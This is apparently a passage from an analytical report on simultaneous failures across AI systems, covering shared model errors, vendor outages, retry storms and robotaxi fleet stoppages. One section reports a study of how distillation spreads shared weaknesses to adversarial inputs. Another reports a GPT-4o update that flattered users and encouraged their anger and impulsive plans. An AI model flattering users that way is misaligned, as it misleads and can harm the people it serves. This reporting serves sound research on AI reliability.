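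Among the 703 possible pairs, those with more of this diversity shared fewer errors on ten separate benchmarks. After adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between diversity and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Average shared failure (where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum) fell from 0.167 among the least diverse pairs to 0.086 among the most diverse, which is still above chance.

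Models of similar accuracy still differed in how much they failed together, which answers part of the objection about capability. But the relation is weak and depends on the shuffling step. Before that correction, pairs with more distant texts shared slightly more errors, not fewer. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen for diversity makes fewer mistakes, or whether the relation holds when models act as agents with tools and memory.

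### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three models made similar errors when forecasting real events. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

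Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise. The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters who know nothing each toss a coin to choose between 25% and 75%, and half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.8 even though their forecasts are unrelated. Two perfectly informed forecasters who both say 60% will also have identical errors, whether or not the event happens. A better test would compare the models' forecasts with the best probabilities available at the time.

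The correlation limits how much accuracy can be gained by averaging the three forecasters. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.77 means that averaging reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, as if there were 1.2 independent forecasters instead of three. Spiro puts that number at 1.3. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no additional forecaster could remove.

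Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved towards the models' answers, but most of this movement was towards the truth. The remaining effect was not statistically significant. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its subjects were unusually skilled forecasters, so it provides little evidence that other people were unaffected.

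### Learning from the same teacher

Models from different developers can become more alike after their release. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models with the same teacher also come to share weaknesses to inputs designed to make them misbehave.

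Researchers measured whether models in a group share weaknesses by counting how many different hostile inputs it takes to make all of them fail. One input is enough if the models share a weakness, but each model needs its own if their weaknesses differ. The models were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Average number of inputs needed | Eight models from five developers | Six models, five of them from one family |
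|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After the first teacher | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After the second teacher | 3.82 | 1.73 |

The more varied group was harder to defeat at the start, which suggests that buying from several developers brings some protection. Shared teachers removed part of that protection. The larger group lost most after the first teacher and the smaller group after the second, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

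Some of the decline may have come from individual models becoming weaker, because a group of weaker models also takes fewer inputs to defeat. In a third group, made up of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15%. The input counts are upper limits, because the search may have missed an input that would have defeated more models at once.

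A buyer may not know that two products have had the same teacher, since their names and their original models can both differ.

### Making several models from one set of data

Suppliers that must learn from the same data may still be able to avoid failing the same people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied this possibility mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They distinguish errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by the data.

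Suppose a trained model has a 20% chance of being wrong about a particular applicant. If the error comes entirely from random choices in training, three models trained separately on the same data are all wrong about her 0.8% of the time. If it comes entirely from which people happened to be in the data, all three are wrong 20% of the time, and training more models on that data does not lower that rate. D'Amour and colleagues drew a similar distinction.

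Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a joint failure from random errors can shrink exponentially as the number of models grows. Their proof requires a training method that, given the same random choices, usually produces the same model from different samples of data.

Missing data limits what any training method can do. If a group of well-qualified applicants makes up one in a thousand of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people contains none of them is 0.999^n. That chance is 37% for 1,000 people, 5% for 3,000 and 1% for about 4,600. If the sample contains none of the group, all the models trained on it may reject the group's members, because nothing in the data shows they are qualified.

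Giving each of three suppliers its own sample of 1,000 people does no better than a shared sample of 3,000, because the protection comes from the additional data and not from the number of suppliers. The chance that all three samples miss the group is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or 5%, the same as for the shared sample.

These results assume that future applicants come from the same population as the training data, so they do not cover a condition that is new to every supplier.

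### From test questions to failures at the same moment

All of these measurements concern whether models fail on the same input. For the failures to be simultaneous, that input or a similar one must also reach many systems at about the same time.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use copies of one diagnostic model, and the model always misreads a certain rash that one patient in a thousand has. Each clinic sees ten patients an hour. On a test that includes the rash, all 1,000 copies misread it. In daily use, about ten of the 10,000 patients seen each hour have the rash, and they turn up at different clinics at different times, so the failures look independent. If an epidemic then gives the rash to half of all patients, the same weakness leads to about 5,000 wrong diagnoses an hour, with several at nearly every clinic.

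The studies support the claim that different models share more errors than they would if they failed independently, and Tieman and Markou's controls make it hard to attribute this to accuracy alone. But benchmark questions are not live shocks, so the studies do not give the probability that a fleet built from those models will fail within the same hour. Ross and colleagues came closer, because the false commentary in their simulated market reached every trading agent at once. Hostile inputs may be the most direct link between shared errors and simultaneous failures, since an attacker can send the same input to many systems on the same day.

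A low correlation between models' errors on a test does not prove that they are safe. Work by D'Amour and colleagues on underspecified models suggests that failures on familiar questions may not reliably predict failures in a new situation.

Closing the gap would require records of when each system failed, on what input and using which model. Such records are hard to assemble because, as Toups and colleagues note, no single organisation can usually see every other organisation's decisions. Even complete records of wrong answers would miss joint failures caused by an outage at a shared supplier.

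## Shared services and updates, 2024 to 2026

A working AI model can still become unusable if its network, login system or configuration files fail. Companies often publish detailed reports after such incidents, so the causes are easier to trace than those of errors shared between models. But outsiders can rarely check the companies' accounts.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file of new search patterns that made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), engineers withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but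 many of them belonged to companies that run critical services. Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it, and staff had to repair many of the others by hand.

The underlying mistake dated from February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Four earlier sets of patterns had worked because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. One pattern in the July file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

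CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did neither for pattern files. The program also contains AI models, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the pattern files.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

The file that stopped much of Cloudflare's network 16 months later did belong to an AI system. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a bot, and website owners can block requests with low scores. The model bases the score on traits of the request, called features. Every five minutes, Cloudflare generated a new file listing these features and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

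Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that engineers had changed the permissions on the database behind this file at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterward, it also returned the same columns from a second database, so the file listed features more than once.

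The software on each server reserved memory for up to 200 features, far more than the approximately 60 in use. When the list exceeded 200, a check returned an error. The program had no code to handle that error, so it stopped and visitors saw an error page. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200, so its account doesn't explain all of the growth.

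The engineers had made the database change gradually, starting with some machines in the cluster. This did not protect the network, because a file produced by any one of them went to every server. Suppose 10% of the machines have the change and each query runs on a machine chosen at random. Then the chance of at least one bad file among the 12 produced in an hour is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Good files alternated with bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also failed at the same time by coincidence, which strengthened their suspicion. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but the engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until about 13:37. They distributed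 an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identified two places where better software could have contained the failure. The program that read the file could have fallen back on safe default settings, and the main program could have let traffic through when the bot detector failed. Cloudflare's own security systems had slowed the repair by keeping staff out of the tools they needed.

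By May 2026, according to Cloudflare (2026), a server that could not read a new file would keep using the old one. If it had no usable old file, it would let traffic through without a proper bot check. Letting traffic through keeps websites open but also admits bots, so an attacker would benefit from triggering this fallback. Cloudflare also set up backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

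### Outages at model providers in 2026

Companies that build on a language model depend on its provider's whole technical operation. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had two outages within three days that were not caused by faults in its models.

OpenAI (2026) explained that on 23 July a supplier's maintenance system worked on more network devices than intended. It removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region, so OpenAI's services could not reach other services they needed. Some users had errors from 7:44 a.m. Pacific time until service began to recover at 11:16 a.m. The supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then switched on in several more regions and blocked OpenAI's traffic, causing a second wave of errors until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI did not explain what had triggered this protection.

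Two days later a configuration update made an internal service unable to retrieve user data. OpenAI (2026) reported that logins and other requests failed in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and in the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Engineers reversed the update after 51 minutes and tried to block it from being reinstalled, but the block failed because of a separate bug. About an hour and a half later an automated system reinstalled the update, causing another 34 minutes of errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted this as the fourth incident in four days on a platform with 900 million weekly users.

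On 3 September 2026, three competing providers had overlapping outages. Errors in three of Anthropic's Claude models began at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Errors in three models at once suggest a problem in something they shared. Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, failed at about 6:30, and OpenAI reported errors at 7:43. All three had restored service by 10:07, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

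SpaceXAI reported a problem in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", companies that use its computers. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) said the problem occurred at about the same time as the other outages, but that it was unclear which partners were affected. OpenAI blamed a routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported no evidence of a shared cause and described a rumoured fourth outage, at Google's Gemini, as less certain.

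The overlap may have been a coincidence. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, in two-hour outages at random moments, all three would be down together about once in 600 years. If partial outages count too, and each provider has some trouble 2% of the time, this would happen about once in ten years. Outages probably also cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers release changes, which would make overlaps more likely. Customers who leave a failed service can also overload the next one, although OpenAI's explanation did not mention this.

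According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The first edition, from January 2025, warned in a section on single points of failure that a flaw in a widely used model could disrupt many organisations at once. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, and its chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, but it still warns about shared vulnerabilities.

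Both editions review existing research and add no new measurements. Their warning about single points of failure rests mainly on how few companies supply the leading models. The outages of 2026 are more direct evidence that many applications can lose service together. There is much less evidence that a defect inside one model could disrupt whole industries at once, partly because no public register records which hospitals or banks use which model.

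### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

Programs usually repeat a request if no answer arrives. This helps when a single message gets lost, but if a whole service slows down, thousands of programs repeat their requests at once, which is called a retry storm. If the repeated requests keep the service overloaded after the original fault has gone, engineers call it a metastable failure.

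Suppose a model provider can process 1,000 requests a second and its customers need 400 answers a second. If an answer doesn't arrive within two seconds, the customers' programs try again, making up to three attempts in total. Normally the first attempt succeeds, so the load is 400 requests a second. Then a fault stops the service for one minute. Every attempt fails, so the programs make all three, and the load rises to 1,200 requests a second.

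When the fault ends, the service has a long queue and 1,200 requests a second are still arriving. It can process only 1,000, so the queue keeps growing. By the time the service answers a request, the program that sent it has timed out and sent it again, so the work is wasted.

| Answers needed per second | Attempts allowed | Normal load | Load after the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 300 | 900 | Queue clears in about 9 minutes |
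| 400 | 3 | 400 | 1,200 | Overload continues |
| 400 | 2 | 400 | 800 | Queue clears in about 4 minutes |

With three attempts, the service can recover by itself only if customers need fewer than 333 answers a second, a third of its capacity. An operator would probably consider a normal load of 30% or 40% safe, but at 40% the service could not recover by itself. Retries can also multiply. If an application makes three attempts and each passes through a software library that makes three of its own, one question can produce nine requests.

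An operator can end such an overload by turning some customers away for a while, adding capacity or discarding requests that have waited too long. Programs can also have circuit breakers, which stop them from sending requests for a time after several failures. After another of its outages, OpenAI planned to test retries and circuit breakers more thoroughly, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a collection of incident summaries.

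Cloudflare had a problem of this kind on 18 November. Customers could not log in to its control panel during the outage. After engineers replaced the bad file, the backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded the panel from 14:40 to 15:30. Engineers ended the overload by letting the system handle more requests at once. Cloudflare published no request counts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the overload would have cleared without intervention.

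### Changes in behaviour

Users notice quickly when a service stops, but a fault that only changes its answers is harder to notice because availability figures stay normal. A single file at Cloudflare caused both kinds of failure while the company was moving customers to a new version of its main program. The new version returned error pages. The old one kept carrying traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked low scores turned away real people.

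An update can also change the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the release on 25 April. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery.

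The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because flattery can improve the result.

Anthropic took weeks to find a fault that affected fewer users. According to the company, from 5 August 2025 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Conversations tended to stay on the same server, so some users kept getting poor answers while others noticed nothing. Two other overlapping faults made the complaints harder to interpret. Anthropic began deploying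 a fix for the misrouting on 4 September.

A customer who sent 200 test questions a day in early August would have had only one or two misrouted, and those answers might still have been right. The GPT-4o update gave nearly all ChatGPT users the same defect within a few days, so it was closer to a simultaneous fleet failure than Anthropic's fault, which affected a minority of users and built up over several weeks.

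### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small part of its fleet first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare released its software this way before November 2025. Each team planned the stages and chose measurements to show whether a release was working. Employees received the release first, then customers on the free plan, then the rest. If a measurement crossed its limit, the system automatically rolled back the release, restoring the previous version.

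Cloudflare's configuration changes, including the feature file, had skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds because the company wanted to respond quickly to attackers. On 5 December 2025 it made another instant change to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in a popular web framework, and 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that such speed was "rarely necessary". After July 2024, CrowdStrike introduced stages for its pattern files, which also had to keep up with attackers.

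Staged releases work best against faults that appear quickly and are easy to measure. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have received it instead of 8.5 million. Subtler faults need a longer wait. Suppose a service normally fails on one request in 1,000 and a new version doubles that rate. After 1,000 requests, the company would expect two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. After 100,000 requests, it would expect 200 errors instead of 100, and chance alone would normally change the total by only about ten.

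A rollback also works only if the machines can still receive it, and the crashed Windows computers could not. In OpenAI's outage of 25 July, the first rollback worked, but the automated system then undid it.

Cloudflare built a system that releases configuration changes in stages, monitors them and can reverse them automatically. In May 2026 the company predicted that a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Its programme of improvements had also caused an outage in February 2026, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to a change meant to replace a risky manual task with a safer automated one.

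### What a short trial misses

A staged rollout has the same limit as a fleet's operating record, since it covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. Suppose a robotaxi company tries new software in one city for seven days, and a power cut puts out all the city's traffic lights once in ten years on average. The chance that the trial includes such a power cut is

7 / 3,652 = 0.19%, or about 0.2%

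The chance of a simultaneous failure is the same for ten cars as for ten thousand, because they share one power grid. This is also true of failures caused by a rare storm.

Adding cars to a trial helps only with events that each car meets separately. If a car encounters a fallen ladder once in ten years, a trial with 1,000 cars would average about two such encounters a week, with an 85% chance of at least one.

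Running the trial for longer is rarely practical. It would have to last about seven years to have a 50% chance of including the power cut. Running a one-week trial in ten cities would raise the chance to about 1.9%, but only if the cities did not lose power together.

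## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together, 2025 and 2026

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity after a fire at a substation, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then crosses in turn. Sometimes it first asks for confirmation from remote assistance staff, who answer the car's questions but don't drive it, and waits for an answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days after the power cut, says the company adopted this check as a precaution in its early days and that it had worked in smaller outages.

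### San Francisco hour by hour

Most of what outsiders know about the day comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that license robotaxis. Waymo (2026) filed its account in January. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency replied on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

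| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way |
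| 5:43 | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later one of them is still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

The company announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., as Mission Local (2025) reported, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

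Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency department director, recalled at a March 2026 hearing that problems started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The city's records partly match her account, because a car was already in the firefighters' way at 2:20 and dispatchers were phoning Waymo from about 3 p.m.

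Cars remained on the streets for a time after the suspension. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars parked or returned to a depot. Many of those cars probably had to cross more junctions where the traffic lights were out on the way.

Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars, and about a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven incidents, a stopped Waymo car blocked a vehicle from Muni, the city's public transport service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many more incidents because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also concedes that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

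Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. A similar problem had occurred during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and Waymo dealt with it only after a text message from the mayor.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and asked Waymo to move the car, then called again at 5:55 to ask when its crew would arrive.

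### Counting the stopped cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, for example, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

The fleet averaged just under two stops per car, but Waymo has not published how many different cars stopped. If half the fleet had no stops of two minutes or longer, the other half averaged nearly four each.

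Not every stop happened at a dark traffic light. The commission's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says its total also includes cars that were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so even if all 1,593 stops had happened at those junctions, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

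More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff had to collect the car in the remaining cases, which numbered at most 64 by the city's count and at least 63 according to SFCTA. The 96% includes any car that eventually drove on, whether it waited three minutes or fifty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo at first would not release even the number of stops. Waymo later published that number voluntarily, but at the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

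### How a queue can stop half a fleet

Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It has not published how many were on duty that evening, how often the cars sent confirmation requests or how long assistants normally take to answer. The calculation below uses the actual number of cars, but its other inputs are assumptions.

If 40 assistants are on duty and each takes half a minute per request, they can clear 80 requests a minute. That is more than enough for 829 cars that each ask once an hour, since they make about 14 requests a minute. If each car instead asks once every five minutes of driving, the total rises to about 166 requests a minute, roughly twice what the assistants can clear.

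A waiting car reaches no new junctions, so it asks nothing more. If W cars are waiting, only 829 − W are driving, and the queue stops growing when

(829 − W) / 5 = 80

This gives W = 429, so more than half of the cars are standing still, and each waits 429 / 80 minutes, or about five minutes and 20 seconds. If all the cars start sending requests more often at the same moment, about 370 are waiting ten minutes later. This queue levels off, unlike one in a retry storm.

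| Cars | Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 60 minutes | 822 | 7 | half a minute |
| 829 | 10 minutes | about 790 | about 40 | half a minute |
| 829 | 5 minutes | 400 | 429 | over 5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 5 minutes | 400 | 1,600 | 20 minutes |

In this example, the assistants can keep up until each car requests help about once every ten minutes, six times the usual rate. Beyond that, delays grow quickly. A similar effect may explain why Waymo noticed little wrong for several hours and then had a backlog at five o'clock.

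If each moving car requests help every five minutes, 40 assistants can keep only 400 cars moving, however large the fleet is, and any additional cars end up in the queue. The operator could therefore take 389 of the 829 cars off the road and still have 400 moving, with the other 40 getting answers in half a minute. This favours suspending service early, because most of the withdrawn cars would otherwise have been standing in the street.

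The real queue must have been shorter than this one or lasted only briefly. With the assumed values, the cars would make 1,593 long stops in about 20 minutes, but Waymo's cars took eleven hours to make that many.

The calculation also leaves out that robotaxis can block one another, which makes queues worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the robotaxis in pictures from that evening were blocking others. If three cars stand in a line and an assistant answers the one at the back first, that car still cannot move. Smith suspects that such a jam is hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent instead of part of one system.

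Smith wrote most of this before Waymo had explained what had happened. He also considered whether the power cut had disabled the mobile network, or whether the cars had rejected the assistants' recommendations. Waymo's account of a backlog supports his suspicion that more requests arrived than the company could manage, but it does not show whether Waymo handled them in a sensible order.

### What Waymo changed

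Waymo added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need to consult remote assistance at dark lights, as its product director Chinmay Jain explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

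Marking the region should help more than hiring a few assistants, because it reduces the number of requests. In the example, if each car asks for help every five minutes, Waymo would need about 76 assistants instead of 40 to avoid a queue. If the cars asked a quarter as often, the original 40 would have time to spare, and about 20 cars would be waiting for an answer at any moment.

The confirmation was there to catch mistakes. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark junction, every car in the region may now make the same mistake without anyone checking. It might also be difficult to get the message to the cars if a disaster damaged the mobile network. Waymo has not published a test of the new system in a large power cut.

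It is also specific to dark traffic lights. On 4 July 2026, crowds, heavy traffic and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some stood for so long that their batteries ran out, so they could not drive away when the road cleared. Tow trucks had to remove several. The trapped cars were a small part of Waymo's fleet.

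### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had a similar stoppage three months after San Francisco's. On the evening of 31 March 2026, its cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan, one of its largest markets. This was the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

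The traffic police said they began receiving calls about stationary cars at around 8:57 p.m. According to Zhang's (2026) summary of their statement in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, the police gave "system failure" as a preliminary explanation and reported no injuries.

A traffic officer gave the usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars in a video by the news outlet The Paper, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Associated Press attributed a similar figure to the police statement, and a later Chinese article put the number at 80 to 100. Baidu had hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, so the share that stopped is uncertain. One hundred cars would be a fifth of a fleet of 500, for instance.

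Lu Guanggu, a passenger, told the Chinese outlet Jiemian that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road and that a 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, he heard a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could have opened the door but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. Another passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

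*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a failure of their driving software. The recorded message fits his explanation, and so many cars stopping at about the same time suggests a problem with a shared service. But a faulty command or update sent to all the cars could have looked the same from the road. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that a break in communication set off an automatic stop, without citing an official finding.

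Baidu has not explained the failure. A Wuhan transport official said on 2 April that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed what triggered the stoppage or what it had repaired. Other operators therefore cannot check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

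### The freeze on Chinese permits

The Chinese government responded in April by halting new robotaxi licences across the industry, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out reviews. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand into more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Reuters could not immediately confirm this.

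After the review ended in late June, some cities gradually began issuing licences again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars reappeared on Wuhan's roads in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported. Later that month, users in one district got their rides, while users in another waited a long time without finding a car.

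The government has also drafted a compulsory national standard for automated driving, which was ready for approval in June. Under the draft, if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, a car must choose a reasonable course of action using its own systems. This rule would address the kind of failure Zhu suspects. Whether it would have kept the cars from stopping in the middle of the ring road depends on what counts as reasonable. Zhu thinks a car should ideally pull over.

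### When a safe stop becomes unsafe

A self-driving car that cannot continue is supposed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can go around it and a remote assistant will probably answer soon. Both are less likely when a hundred cars stop in one district.

Suppose an ambulance can reach a house by any of five narrow streets, and one stopped car blocks a street. One stopped robotaxi leaves four streets open, but if 20 stop, each on one of the five streets at random, there is a 94% chance that all five are blocked. Each car has done what its designers intended, as did the trading systems that paused together in May 2010.

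Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the main technical standard for automated driving, should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under the standard, a level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a moving lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

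Such a minimum would help with stops like those on Wuhan's ring road, which are dangerous even for one car. If it applied to each car separately, it would not fully solve the problem in San Francisco, because cars can also fill all the roadside spaces. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have therefore called for emergency plans that cover the whole fleet and account for overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews.

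Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the vehicles, since Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, and asked what would happen if thousands of robotaxis blocked the roads after an earthquake.

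Waymo said it did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to take passengers safely to their destinations. This defence is partly reasonable, because stranding passengers in the dark partway through a journey is also risky. But an operator can stop accepting new passengers while it finishes the trips already under way. Waymo did so at 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after requests had begun to build up. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, called the company's delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable" and promised that it would not happen again.

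The company also pointed to its safety record, which it says shows 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers have. Even if that figure is right, it may be of little use in judging this problem, because it measures collisions over many miles of mostly ordinary driving and may not count a car that sits in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### One car in a flood

A uniform fleet also has an important advantage, which Waymo used four months after the power cut. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes what followed.

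On the same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and added weather controls to limit where and when they could drive if they were at higher risk of encountering a flooded high-speed road. It applied these restrictions to all 3,791 affected vehicles. Its safety board decided on a formal recall four days later, and the company filed the report on 6 May, while it was still developing a permanent remedy.

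All 3,791 vehicles had the same defect, so one car's mistake was enough to reveal it in the others. If each car met a dangerous flood once in ten years on average, the fleet would meet about one a day. A private driver with the same bad habit might not discover it for years, and other drivers would learn nothing from it. Waymo also owned every car, so it did not need to contact owners or wait for them to visit a garage.

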